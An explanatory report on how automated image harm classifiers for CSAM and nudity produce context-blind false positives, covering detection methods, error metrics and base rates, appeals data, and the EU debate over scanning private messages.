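# Measuring context-blind false positives in automated harm classifiers for images

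## How image harm classifiers work and what a context-blind error is

Image harm classifiers are programs that online services use to find images that their rules or the law forbid, such as pornography, gore and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). People upload too much for any staff to review. Microsoft alone processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 while searching for CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of how companies scan messaging and email services.

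Suppose a parent photographs a rash on a small child's groin and sends the picture to a doctor. The picture shows an unclothed child at close range, as does a lot of the abusive material on which companies train their classifiers, so a classifier that uses only pixels may well give the two similar scores. The photograph is acceptable because of why the parent took it and who was meant to receive it, and neither fact is in the pixels. Google's systems flagged photographs of this kind that two fathers had taken, one in San Francisco and one in Houston.

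In this report, a context-blind false positive is an image that a system flags because it looks like prohibited material, even though its purpose or setting makes it acceptable under the rule applied. These errors are hard to measure mainly because whether an image is acceptable depends on which rule is applied.

### Four ways of reaching a flag

The oldest method in wide use is hash matching. After someone finds an abusive image and confirms what it is, software computes a hash, a compact fingerprint of the image, and a database stores the hash without the image. When a user uploads a file, the service computes its hash and looks for a match in the database. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, whereas a perceptual hash still matches after cropping, resizing or filtering. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, uses perceptual hashes. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine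 Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) reports more than 6.3 million hashes in the database of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of this material, and more than 29 million in databases around the world.

A parent's new photograph of a rash is not in any hash database, so hash matching should not flag it. The Tech Coalition, an industry body, explains in *Understanding CSAM detection* that hash matching cannot identify "never-before-hashed" material. False positives can still occur when two unrelated pictures yield close fingerprints. The European Commission repeats an estimate from 2019 congressional testimony that PhotoDNA produces no more than one false positive in 50 billion. Human error can also cause false positives. If a reviewer once confirmed an innocent picture as abusive, every later copy will match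 perfectly. To guard against this, Google checks each hash it receives from outside before using it, according to its then head of trust and safety operations, Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*.

Companies use trained classifiers to catch new material. A developer collects images with labels, such as "pornographic" and "neutral", and adjusts the weights of a neural network until its scores agree with the labels. The trained network can then score any image, including one that nobody has seen before. *Introducing Safer Predict* describes a commercial classifier that Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, trained on confirmed CSAM to estimate the likelihood that an image contains CSAM. The *Safer Impact Report 2026* states that Thorn's classifiers flagged over 3.84 million files as potential new CSAM for further review.

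A classifier estimates a likelihood, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image is flagged. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined three publicly available systems for spotting images "not safe for work". In their notation, a system flags image I when C(I) > t, where C(I) is the score that classifier C gives the image and t is the threshold. One of the three is a convolutional network (a standard design for recognising images) that scores each picture from 0 to 1 under five headings: porn, hentai, sexy, drawings and neutral. It flags a picture when the porn score exceeds 0.7. That threshold is a choice that doesn't follow from the definition of pornography, and a lower one would catch more pornography but also flag more images that aren't pornographic.

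Embedding comparison needs no labelled examples of its own. It uses a general model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to convert images and text into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that an image's embedding is close to that of a text describing it. The operator writes down some forbidden concepts and computes an embedding for each. The system then computes an embedding for every incoming image, measures how closely it points in the same direction as each concept's embedding, and flags the image if any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept. The version that Leu and colleagues audited uses 17 concepts, whose wording its developers had not revealed. It is built into the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 and replaces flagged outputs with a black square. Discord also built its detector for new CSAM on CLIP. Its engineers first used the model to measure how similar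 images are to each other, then found that the information it captures about what images depict helped detect abuse that was not yet in any database.

The systems described so far take their rule from a database, the labels on the training images or a short list of concepts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, can be given the rule in writing when it judges an image. In the typical arrangement, used in *SafetyPairs* (2025), the model receives an image with a written policy on what is safe and unsafe, and returns a verdict with a rationale. Some of these models are general-purpose, while others are guard models, specialised in judging content against a set of harm categories. In principle, an operator can change the rule by rewording the policy, without retraining the model. *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces a guard model, gives an example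 in which a user first instructs the model to treat nude art as adult content and then to treat it as normal. SafeVision followed both instructions, while two large general models of the time, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, failed to. This is a single showcase example from a developer, so it doesn't measure how often models follow such instructions, but it does show that a model can fail to apply a rule in its prompt.

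So the rash photograph is a problem for every method except hash matching. It is hard to say how much of the detection those other methods do. Jasper wrote in 2022 that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known material. Google's more recent figure combines hash matching with machine learning. In *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, Brooks (2026) wrote that automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content the company reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025.

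### From the flag to the police

The next step depends on the service. An image generator shows a black square in place of the image, and the process ends there without human review. Suspected CSAM on a large platform goes through many more steps.

Google's help page describes the process the parent's photograph would go through. A classifier scores the picture above the threshold. Because it matches no known hash, a trained reviewer looks at it before the company acts. If the reviewer decides that the picture is innocent, the parent may never learn that it was flagged. If the reviewer confirms it as CSAM, Google removes the image and reports it to NCMEC through the CyberTipline. The report may contain the picture itself, information identifying the user and the child, and what Google's *What is CSAM?* calls "other helpful contextual data". NCMEC can pass the report to police forces around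 the world. Google may also examine the rest of the account, including surrounding content and metadata, and then issue a warning, restrict some products or disable the account. The user can appeal up to twice. According to Brooks, this process produced 53,000 reports to NCMEC in 30 days.

The order of the steps varies. In 2023, Discord described a process that automatically removes an image matching a known hash and then sends it to internal review, with a permanent ban and a report if staff confirm it. Staff also review anything that is not an exact match. When they confirm a new image, they add it to the PhotoDNA database, so other platforms can detect it automatically. This is useful when the reviewer is right, but if the reviewer has misjudged a medical photograph, the mistake becomes a hash match, which people tend to regard as the most reliable evidence.

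A figure for "errors" can therefore refer to pictures that scored above a threshold, pictures that a person wrongly confirmed, accounts that a company wrongly closed, or reports that it should not have sent. These numbers can differ by orders of magnitude for the same service in the same month.

### The basic measures

In general use, a false positive is an acceptable image that the system flags, and a false negative is a rule-breaking image that it lets through. The European Commission notes that reducing one typically increases the other, and that a provider can set the balance to suit its service. The other measures are all fractions, and they are easiest to tell apart by their denominators. The invented counts below describe a classifier that has examined 100,000 images.

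| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all images examined that break the rule, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking images that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the rule, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

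A classifier that wrongly flags only one acceptable image in a hundred can still be wrong in eleven flags out of twelve when acceptable images outnumber those that break the rule by a thousand to one. On a test set where half the images break the rule, the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, has a precision of 99%. Developers often use such test sets because they need plenty of both kinds of image to learn anything from the test. The precision they measure does not carry over to a stream of family photographs, where far fewer images break the rule.

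The European Commission states that Thorn's classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate", but the second figure does not follow from the first. Both can hold only if a fairly large share of the images examined is abusive. That share would be about 9% if the classifier caught every abusive image, and higher if it missed some. According to Microsoft's figures in the same document, the company identified 0.00027% of processed items as CSAM. If that were the true base rate, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce at most 2,700 correct flags and about a million wrong ones per billion items, a precision below 0.3%. The true base rate is presumably higher, because Microsoft's share counts only what the company found, but precision would stay below 3% even if the rate were ten times higher. Nobody has suggested that Microsoft runs Thorn's classifier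 this way, but the calculation shows that readers can learn very little from a precision figure about what happens to ordinary users unless they also know the base rate.

Companies do not calculate error rates the same way either. In the data that the Commission collected, Google's "error ratio" is the number of automatically flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all flagged items. This equals one minus precision, and in 2023 it was 18 out of 1,576, for hash matching only. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, divides the items it restored and the account actions it reversed by all the items it acted on, so its result depends on how many people appeal. LinkedIn divides by the number of appeals. It had none, so the result is zero divided by zero, which the table reports as 0%. None of these is a false positive rate, because that requires dividing by the number of acceptable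 images.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) sets out the implementing rules for the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. Platforms must report "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and explain how they calculated them. Recall cannot be calculated from removed content alone because it depends on what a system missed, so a platform must also sample what stayed up. The list does not include the false positive rate. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight large platforms' first reports under the new common format and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, to varying degrees, at all eight. They also used the 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that those platforms sent to a public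 database for the second half of 2025. These records hold only metadata and cannot be traced to specific content, so outsiders cannot use them to find out whether a removed picture was a medical photograph.

### Four different things called false positives

Even with the right fraction, one still has to decide which events to count. People use "false positive" for at least four kinds of event, and only one of them is a context-blind error.

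A system makes an error of perception when it is wrong about what a picture shows. For example, the embedding system that Leu and colleagues audited flagged sausages, bananas and donuts. In 2026, Discord's similarity matching flagged chessboards and Minecraft inventories as known abusive material, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. Context would not have made the chessboards any more or less acceptable, because the images were harmless to begin with.

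The rash photograph is an example of a context error. The system correctly detects a naked child but wrongly classifies the picture as harmful. Many of the pictures of children that the three audited classifiers flagged showed babies without clothes or in diapers. These also look like context errors, but the score alone cannot confirm this, because the network may have responded to exposed skin or to something else in the frame.

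One can at least ask a vision-language model what it perceives in an image. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) asks a model two questions about each of 60 pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe. One question tests whether the model has perceived the relevant detail, and the other asks for a safety verdict. Qwen2.5-VL perceived both images correctly in 51 pairs but gave the right verdict on both in only 28, so perception was not the cause in at least 23 of the 32 pairs it misjudged. For InternVL3 the numbers were 48 and 15. Most of these failures were unsafe images judged safe, so they are not a count of context-blind false positives, but such a count would require asking about perception and safety separately in the same way.

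A classifier also makes no error when it correctly applies a disputed rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that the company removes content that endangers children, including child nudity, "regardless of the context or the person's motivation for sharing it". Meta considers motive only afterwards, when it decides whether to disable the account as well. If a mother posts a bath-time picture that falls under this rule and Meta takes it down, she may be right to think the rule foolish, but the classifier has done what Meta wanted. If Google flagged the same picture, it would be a mistake by its own account, since Jasper names a child playing in the bathtub as benign imagery that the company's systems "will not" flag.

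Finally, the procedure after the flag can fail. Discord meant to pause a user's uploads while staff looked at a flagged image, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585*, a bug turned the pauses into bans and then kept cleared accounts from being restored automatically. More than 8,000 people lost their accounts, according to *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026). The bans came from both a bad match and a broken workflow, and a better classifier would have fixed only the bad match.

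A measurement that combines errors of perception, missing context and disagreements over policy is not much use to anyone who wants to reduce false positives. More training images of chessboards may fix an error of perception, but they won't help the parent, and neither more data nor more context will help someone who disagrees with Meta's policy. The usual formula still combines all three. Leu and colleagues ran their classifiers on images that they took to be safe, so they counted every flag as an error, whether the image showed a donut or a naked baby. They then divided the number of flags by the number of images to get the false positive rate.

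The formula also depends on a definition of "safe". *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) illustrates this with SafeEditBench, which labels one set of images under five policies. One policy forbids any picture of a kiss. Another allows kissing but forbids things such as desecrated national symbols, extreme violence and the disclosure of secrets. Flagging a photograph of a wedding kiss is correct under the first policy but a false positive under the second. Two studies that use different policies can therefore correctly report different false positive rates for the same model on the same images.

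### Where the context is

The information that would show an image is harmless can be in three places, and how far we can fault a system for missing it depends on where it is.

Some of the context is visible in the image itself. A gilt frame and a gallery wall mark a nude as a painting, and a gloved hand or a ruler beside a rash suggests a clinic. Meta's rule for adults, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, relies on such details because it allows photographs of real-world paintings and sculptures but removes digital images of nudity, whether or not they look photorealistic. A classifier that works from pixels could in principle learn the difference. If it flags the oil painting, it has failed to use information that was in the image.

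Some of the context is in the accompanying post, such as the caption, the name of the group, or the question the picture answers. A close-up of a breast above the words "how to check for lumps" is a health guide, but without those words its purpose is unclear. Hash matching and image-only classifiers do not use captions. A vision-language model can if the service supplies the text with the picture, but the setup in *SafetyPairs* includes only an image and a policy.

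Some context is outside both. The parent's photograph may have no caption, and it may have reached the company's servers because the phone backs up its camera roll overnight, before the parent has sent it to anyone. The nurse asked for the picture by telephone, and the appointment is recorded in a clinic's booking system. Google's review of surrounding content might find a message to the doctor if there was one in the same account, but Google says it does this review after it has identified the image as CSAM.

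## Four views of the errors and their remedy

People draw different conclusions from cases like those of the two fathers. Companies that scan for abuse, and the child-protection bodies that receive their reports, believe that mistakes are rare and that the abuse they find justifies the scanning. Privacy advocates think software should not scan family photographs at all. Some machine-learning researchers blame classifiers that process only pixels, and expect better results from models that are also given the accompanying text and the written rule. Other critics are more troubled that Google reported the fathers to the authorities and closed their accounts after the images were flagged. Several of the organisations below hold more than one of these views.

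### Errors are rare, and the abuse found justifies the search

The case for detection starts with the amount of abuse it uncovers. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the organisation received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, and online services attached 61.8 million images, videos and other files to theirs. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. Neither of the larger totals is a count of confirmed abuse, and more than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found possible CSAM in training data and sent nothing that would help police find an offender or a victim. The 53,000 urgent reports would still be a strong argument for detection even if much of the rest were useless, although image scanning did not produce all of them.

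Google says that one of its reports, which contained images of elementary school children in a classroom, some of which Google had never seen before, led police to identify and protect two of the children. It says another report led to a medical professional who had abused patients. This second case qualifies the example of the rash by showing that a medical relationship does not by itself make a picture of a child innocent.

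Hash matching finds only images that someone has already confirmed. Thorn argues that new images deserve particular attention because they "can represent a child in active abuse". By contrast, NCMEC still receives copies of one child's images after 20 years of circulation. A service that used only hash matching would not flag the parent's photo of the rash, but it would miss new pictures from the classroom until someone else had found them.

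Google's best-known claim about how rare the errors are concerns comparison with known images, where context errors hardly arise. Jasper wrote in 2022 that Google maintains "an incredibly low false positive rate" by using confirmed CSAM to find identical or similar material, but gave no number. In the same post, Jasper credited hash matching, AI and trained reviewers together with keeping the rate "extremely low", which describes the errors that remain after reviewers have discarded the classifier's mistakes.

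For new images, Google relies on recognising harmless bath pictures and on human review. It says it keeps updating its approach to "consider context and nuance". Google gives no false positive rate for the classifier.

According to Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026), its customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025. Thorn's classifiers flagged 3.84 million of them, or about one in 108,000. If customers ran the classifiers on every file, fewer than one file in 100,000 would have been a false positive even if every flag was wrong. This is probably the best support for the word "rare". But a large share of the flags could still be wrong, and Thorn does not report how many flags reviewers confirmed.

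Thorn also has a reason to expect fewer errors from its classifiers than from general moderation tools. A general tool might combine an age estimate with a detector trained on adult pornography, and a picture of a toddler in a bath could trigger both. Thorn trains its classifiers on confirmed CSAM from NCMEC and other partners, so they could learn to distinguish abuse from bath time if their developers also train them on many innocent pictures of unclothed children. In July, Thorn (2026) added what it calls context labels, which grade nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content so that reviewers can find the most severe cases first. These labels describe what the picture shows, so a reviewer who saw correct labels on the rash photograph still would not learn from them that a nurse had asked for it.

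The political argument is most heated in the European Union, where messaging services need an exemption from privacy law to scan private messages. The old exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. According to EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, a new one runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* argues that governments should let platforms use a range of strategies against exploitation, even as an exception to a general ban on screening. NCMEC found that reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% after the restriction first took effect in December 2020. The drop suggests how much of the reporting depends on the exemption, though it doesn't measure any change in the number of children helped.

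The European Commission reviewed the old exemption in 2025 and cautiously favoured detection. It found that reviewers confirm the overwhelming majority of automatically flagged material. It considered the data too thin to establish whether the scanning was proportionate, but concluded that there were "no indications" that it was not. The privacy campaigner Patrick Breyer read the same document as an admission of failure. In his *Chat control evaluation report*, he stresses the missing data, the significant error rates and the lack of any link between scanning and convictions. The two sides mostly agree on which data are missing, but disagree about who bears the burden of proof without them. The Commission's finding on confirmed flags is weak evidence about classifiers because it depends heavily on hash matching.

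### Appearance cannot establish harm

Kate Klonick, who teaches law at St. John's University, told the New York Times that it is hard to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it. The remark also appears in Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*.

If a classifier's score C(I) depends only on the image I, some errors are logically unavoidable. A parent's photograph and an identical one taken by an abuser must get the same score. Any threshold either flags both or passes both, so the classifier will be wrong about one of them however it is trained. This argument doesn't establish how often such pairs occur. Much abuse imagery looks nothing like a picture that a parent would send to a doctor, and for that material the image alone may be enough to classify it correctly.

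A human reviewer who sees only the picture faces the same limit. Google told Gizmodo that its team consults paediatricians to identify users who may be seeking medical advice. That may well help when a swelling is clearly visible, but Google's staff reviewed the fathers' photographs and the company still reported both men. Klonick was most concerned about the reporting, saying that a mistake would be "problematic" if it affected only what people could post but is "doubly dangerous" when it also sends someone's name to the police.

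The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, goes further. It accepts that CSAM does real harm and that companies should look for new ways to fight it, and it suggests better reporting tools, warning messages and analysis of metadata (information such as who sent a file and when). But it also wants end-to-end encryption for private conversations, encrypted backups, and a requirement that police get a warrant before looking at anyone's files. Google could not have scanned the Houston father's stored photographs if they had been in an encrypted backup that it could not open.

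An abuser's backup would not have been scanned either. According to the European Commission, the number of reports NCMEC received worldwide fell from 35.9 million in 2023 to under 20 million in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of that fall to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for CSAM. Citing a survey, the Commission also notes that providers do not consider metadata an effective way to detect CSAM, so one of EFF's substitutes may work poorly.

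EFF worries about more than the false accusation. Company staff and police who look through a parent's files may find evidence of drug use or some other offence that nobody had suspected. Police quickly cleared the two fathers, but a gay parent in a town with hostile police has more to fear from a report, and a parent in an autocracy may get no fair hearing. These arguments are about how bad an error can be, so they hold even if errors are few.

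EFF's numbers are weaker. It concedes that it does not know how many people Google has wrongly accused, but suggests that it could be "hundreds, or thousands". As evidence that scans are inaccurate, it cites a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, three-quarters of which had shared images without malice, for example out of outrage or in poor humour. But an abuse image forwarded in outrage is still an abuse image, so the scan may have been right. EFF also mistakenly treats a European commissioner's claim of accuracy "significantly above 90%" as a false positive rate above 90%. Its concern about false positives is still sound, given how many messages such a system would scan.

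Probably no accuracy figure would satisfy EFF, which sees no way to protect human rights while AI scans people's messages for wrongdoing. In its view, the scanning is itself wrong, and false positives make it worse. Other opponents put more weight on reliability. According to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), 594 researchers had signed an open letter by 1 December warning that nobody can trust current technology to detect CSAM and grooming reliably. Better classifiers would weaken the researchers' objection but not EFF's.

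### Newer models can supply much of the missing context

Platform rules have become very long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. They argue that human moderators cannot keep that much detail in mind for every post, and that older automated systems match patterns and miss nuance. A vision-language model can process the whole policy and has learned a good deal about the world from the internet.

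Majumdar and colleagues divide a policy into what it forbids, why, and how moderators should apply it. The last part includes the exceptions, which matter most here because they often make a nude or a wound acceptable. A conventional classifier can learn an exception only from training images that illustrate it, whereas a vision-language model can take the written exception as input. On ModerationBench, the researchers' collection of Bluesky posts, models flagged too many posts when given only the names and definitions of the harms. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates.

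Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position by studying art in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*. They further trained three image-only NSFW classifiers on pornography and on nudes from an online art collection. The classifiers became very good at distinguishing new samples from the two sources, but they still recognised only about 60% of the works as safe when tested on 143 contemporary artworks that artists had seen removed from social media. The researchers concluded that visual information might not be enough and tried CLIP. It recognised more of the removed art as safe than any of the three classifiers, but let through more pornography than two of them.

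CLIP's only information about each work came from its pixels; it was not given an artist's caption or the name of a gallery. The researchers supplied ten phrases of their own, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity", and classified each picture by the phrases closest to it. The improvement came from reading the pixels with a model that had learned from millions of captions what art tends to look like, so it doesn't show what context about each work would add. Riccio and colleagues say that image-and-text models "show promise" but that a strictly technical solution will have difficulty overcoming the lack of context, and they suggest asking art experts which features a system should consider.

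Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said in July 2026 that the company's latest tools catch 10% more violations than its human moderators and make 13% fewer mistakes (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). He said Meta's older tools were responsible for the five bans that the New York Times had asked about. The percentages cover moderation as a whole, so the overall mistake rate could fall while errors on painted nudes and medical pictures stayed the same.

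A model can also misapply a rule even when it is given the full text. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) breaks platform policies into 93 basic rules and 92 relations between them, then tests whether models can determine which rules a case activates, how those rules interact and whether there is enough evidence to decide. The best of ten models scored only 64.8 out of 100 at working out the relations between rules. The test of sufficient evidence is most relevant to the rash photograph, since the right answer there may be that nobody can tell from the picture. That answer doesn't supply the missing context, but it leaves the decision open for someone who can find out more.

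### Most of the damage comes after the flag

When an image generator wrongly flags an image, the user sees a black square. In the San Francisco case, a wrong flag led to a police investigation, and a father lost his email account, his phone number and the record of his son's first years. The software may have made the same kind of mistake in both cases, but the consequences differ because of what the company does after the flag.

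Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, took this approach in 2021 after Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer. The Board asked for better detection, but it also asked Meta to tell users when automation had removed their content and to let them appeal to a human. That demand has become more pressing since March 2026, when Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition for explanations of bans and human review of appeals. EFF makes a similar complaint about Google, which it says destroyed the fathers' accounts "without warning and without due process".

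Appeals matter especially for errors of context, because the user is often the only person who knows why a picture exists. An appeal can add evidence that a second review of the image would miss, such as the message from the doctor. Jasper accepted this point in 2022 and promised that Google would let users submit more context, including documents from independent professionals or the police. According to EFF, the San Francisco father had already sent Google the police finding that no crime had occurred, and the company still refused to restore his account.

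Meta's claim that its tools make fewer mistakes than staff doesn't really address the petitioners' complaint, because a more accurate system can still leave a wrongly banned user with nobody to explain things to. But human review cannot be the whole remedy, since human reviewers had already seen the fathers' photographs.

Procedure would matter even if every classifier were perfect. In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review), Vera Wilde of the Charité hospital in Berlin describes around 2,300 cases that prosecutors in one German state declined to investigate in 2024. Someone had hijacked the accounts and posted abuse material from them, so the flags could be correct about the images even though the reports pointed to innocent people.

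An appeal cannot undo some harms, such as a police search or a stranger having seen a family's photographs. Companies also cannot always give early and full notice. Jasper wanted to give suspended users more detailed reasons, but only to the extent that this did not endanger children or interfere with an investigation.

### Where the views are compatible

Some of the apparent conflict arises because people are defending different methods. In Google's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, a joint statement from April 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap name only one detection technology, hash matching. Wilde, writing in Internet Policy Review, wants the law to treat known and new material separately and to require a credible validation plan before anyone deploys detection of new material. A company could accept both requirements and continue hash matching. EFF would still object,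 pointing out that reviewers at LinkedIn confirmed CSAM in only 31 of 75 accounts reported after matches.

European negotiators are arguing over much the same boundary. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by late November they had not agreed on whether voluntary scanning may extend to new material, or whether detection should require specific targets and a judge's approval. Their next meeting is due on 8 December.

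The type of image also matters. Majumdar and colleagues work with public posts, where a caption may explain a picture, while Klonick was talking about photographs that two fathers had taken for a doctor. Both views could be right, because a model could get much better at recognising breast-examination guides and remain useless on an uncaptioned picture in a private backup.

Better models could also improve appeals. Majumdar and colleagues asked their models to justify each verdict briefly and cite the policy passages that supported it. A platform could include these in its notice to the user, who would then know which assumption to correct. The stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, but it would give the user more to respond to than a ban with no explanation. Child-protection bodies also have reason to want fuller reports, because more than 10% of those that companies sent to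 NCMEC in 2025 lacked the information needed to work out where the offence had occurred.

Privacy and child protection are harder to reconcile, even though both sides say they want both. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that gets abuse imagery removed from the internet, organised the *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), whose signatories call both rights legitimate and ask for a law that honours each. Measuring false positives cannot settle the disagreement, because the signatories say that effective protection cannot last without voluntary detection, whereas EFF wants encryption that would make such detection impossible in private conversations.

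### The questions on which they part

Evidence can help with five other questions.

1. How often do the errors occur? The case for detection needs a low error rate on new images in particular, and it matters whether companies count before or after human review.

2. Are the errors concentrated? A rate that is tiny across all uploads could still be high for parents of sick children or for artists who paint nudes. In that case the average would be little comfort to the people who bear the errors.

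3. Do newer models judge context better? A drop in false positives is not enough to show this, because a model that flags less of everything will also flag fewer innocent pictures. A fair test has to check that the model still catches the harmful ones.

4. Can the system get the context at all? To learn that a nurse had asked for a photograph, Google might have to read the family's messages, which is the very intrusion that EFF wants to prevent. More context could mean fewer false accusations and more surveillance.

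5. Do review and appeal repair the mistakes? The European Commission found large differences between companies in how many users appealed and how many succeeded. It could draw no conclusions from them, because the companies had not explained why they reinstated accounts or content.

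## How often legitimate images are flagged

Suppose a service examines 100 million images, of which 1,000 break its rule. Its classifier has 90% recall, so it catches 900 of them. Its false positive rate is only 0.1%, but the classifier still wrongly flags about 100,000 of the remaining 99,999,000 images. The service's reviewers get about 101,000 flags, of which only 900 are right, a precision of 0.9%.

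If engineers could cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001% (one acceptable image in 100,000), without reducing recall, wrong flags would fall to about 1,000 and precision would rise to about 47%. Slightly more than half of the flagged images would still be acceptable.

The assumed base rate of one image in 100,000 may well be too high for some services. LinkedIn found two CSAM images among more than 25 million European images and videos in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). At that rate, the improved classifier would produce about seven correct flags for every 1,000 incorrect ones. LinkedIn's true rate is presumably higher, because the Commission names only Google and the social app Yubo as using classifiers to look for new material, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher to match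 the assumed rate.

### What an average hides

These calculations treat every acceptable image as equally likely to be flagged, which is unrealistic. Suppose users also upload 10,000 acceptable medical photographs, and the classifier flags 30% of them, a rate invented for illustration. This small group of difficult images would add 3,000 false positives to the total.

| False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
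|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% for every image | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% for every image | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.001%, plus 10,000 medical photographs at 30% | 900 | about 4,000 | 18% |

The medical photographs make up 0.01% of uploads and about three quarters of the wrong flags in the last row. The overall false positive rate is now 0.004%, so the company could truthfully say that it wrongly flags only one acceptable image in 25,000. But each picture a parent uploads of a rash would still have a three in ten chance of being wrongly flagged, 30,000 times the chance for an ordinary picture.

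With the cruder classifier, which wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary images, the same 3,000 medical photographs would be only about 3% of the wrong flags. As a classifier makes fewer mistakes on beach scenes and sausages, a growing share of its remaining errors will come from the kinds of image it hasn't improved on. A company can therefore report fewer wrong flags for years while the parent's photographs remain just as likely to be flagged.

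### What a company can learn from its own flags

A company that reviews only the images it has flagged can measure precision at its current threshold, but not recall. It can also estimate its false positive rate by dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of all images its classifier processed, since nearly all of those are acceptable. Outsiders can do the same only if the company publishes both numbers, and Google, Meta and Yubo did not give the Commission the volumes they had processed.

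The calculation also depends on the reviewers being right. If they confirm a context error, the company counts it as a correct detection. Under the method Google used for the Commission, the flags on the two fathers' photographs would count as correct.

Appeals bring in someone who knows the context, but only when that person complains. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), Instagram removed 1,702,347 items in the European Union for adult nudity and sexual activity in the first half of 2025, about 92% of them automatically. Users complained about 364,143 removals, or 21%, and Meta restored 215,448 items.

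If every removal that nobody contested was correct, about 13% of the removals were wrong. If the uncontested removals were wrong as often as the contested ones, the figure is 59%. The true share is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to complain, but many of them won't bother. The range is approximate, since some of the complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods. Both figures are shares of removals, so they don't measure what fraction of all acceptable nudes Instagram took down.

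Appeals are even rarer when images are flagged as CSAM. In 2023, Meta acted on about 3.6 million items from European users under the scanning rules, and users appealed about 7% of these decisions. Meta reversed 11,600 decisions, which is 0.32% of the total but 4.6% of those appealed. Offenders have reason not to appeal, but a parent may also be too frightened to appeal after learning that a company considers a family photograph to be child abuse.

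Meta warns in the Instagram report that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". A platform may restore an image because its rule has changed, and it may refuse to restore a harmless one because the second reviewer knows no more than the first.

Outside bodies sometimes overturn platforms' decisions for reasons other than wrongful removal. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act, overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its early rulings. According to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, these reversals include default rulings for users in cases where the platform never sent the content. The centre also hears complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up, as its *Transparency Report* (2026) explains,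 so some of its reversals correct false negatives.

The same caution applies to the largest figure of this kind. The European Commission counts 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed through the platforms' own systems under the Act. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. These reversals cover every kind of content and rule, and nobody knows how many of the decisions that users did not appeal were also wrong.

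### Random samples and the 3/n bound

Random sampling doesn't depend on who complains. Researchers can measure a false positive rate directly by drawing images at random from all uploads, deciding which are acceptable, and counting how many of those the classifier flags. It takes less work to draw a random sample of the flags, find the share that are wrong, and scale up using the total number of images examined. Measuring recall is much harder. In the opening example, the classifier missed 100 abusive images among almost 100 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to look at about a million private pictures to find one.

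A test that finds no errors limits how high the false positive rate can plausibly be, though the rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of wrongly flagging none of n randomly chosen acceptable images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A clean test on 3,000 acceptable images therefore gives 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below about 0.1%. To support a claim of 0.001%, the test would need 300,000 acceptable images and no errors.

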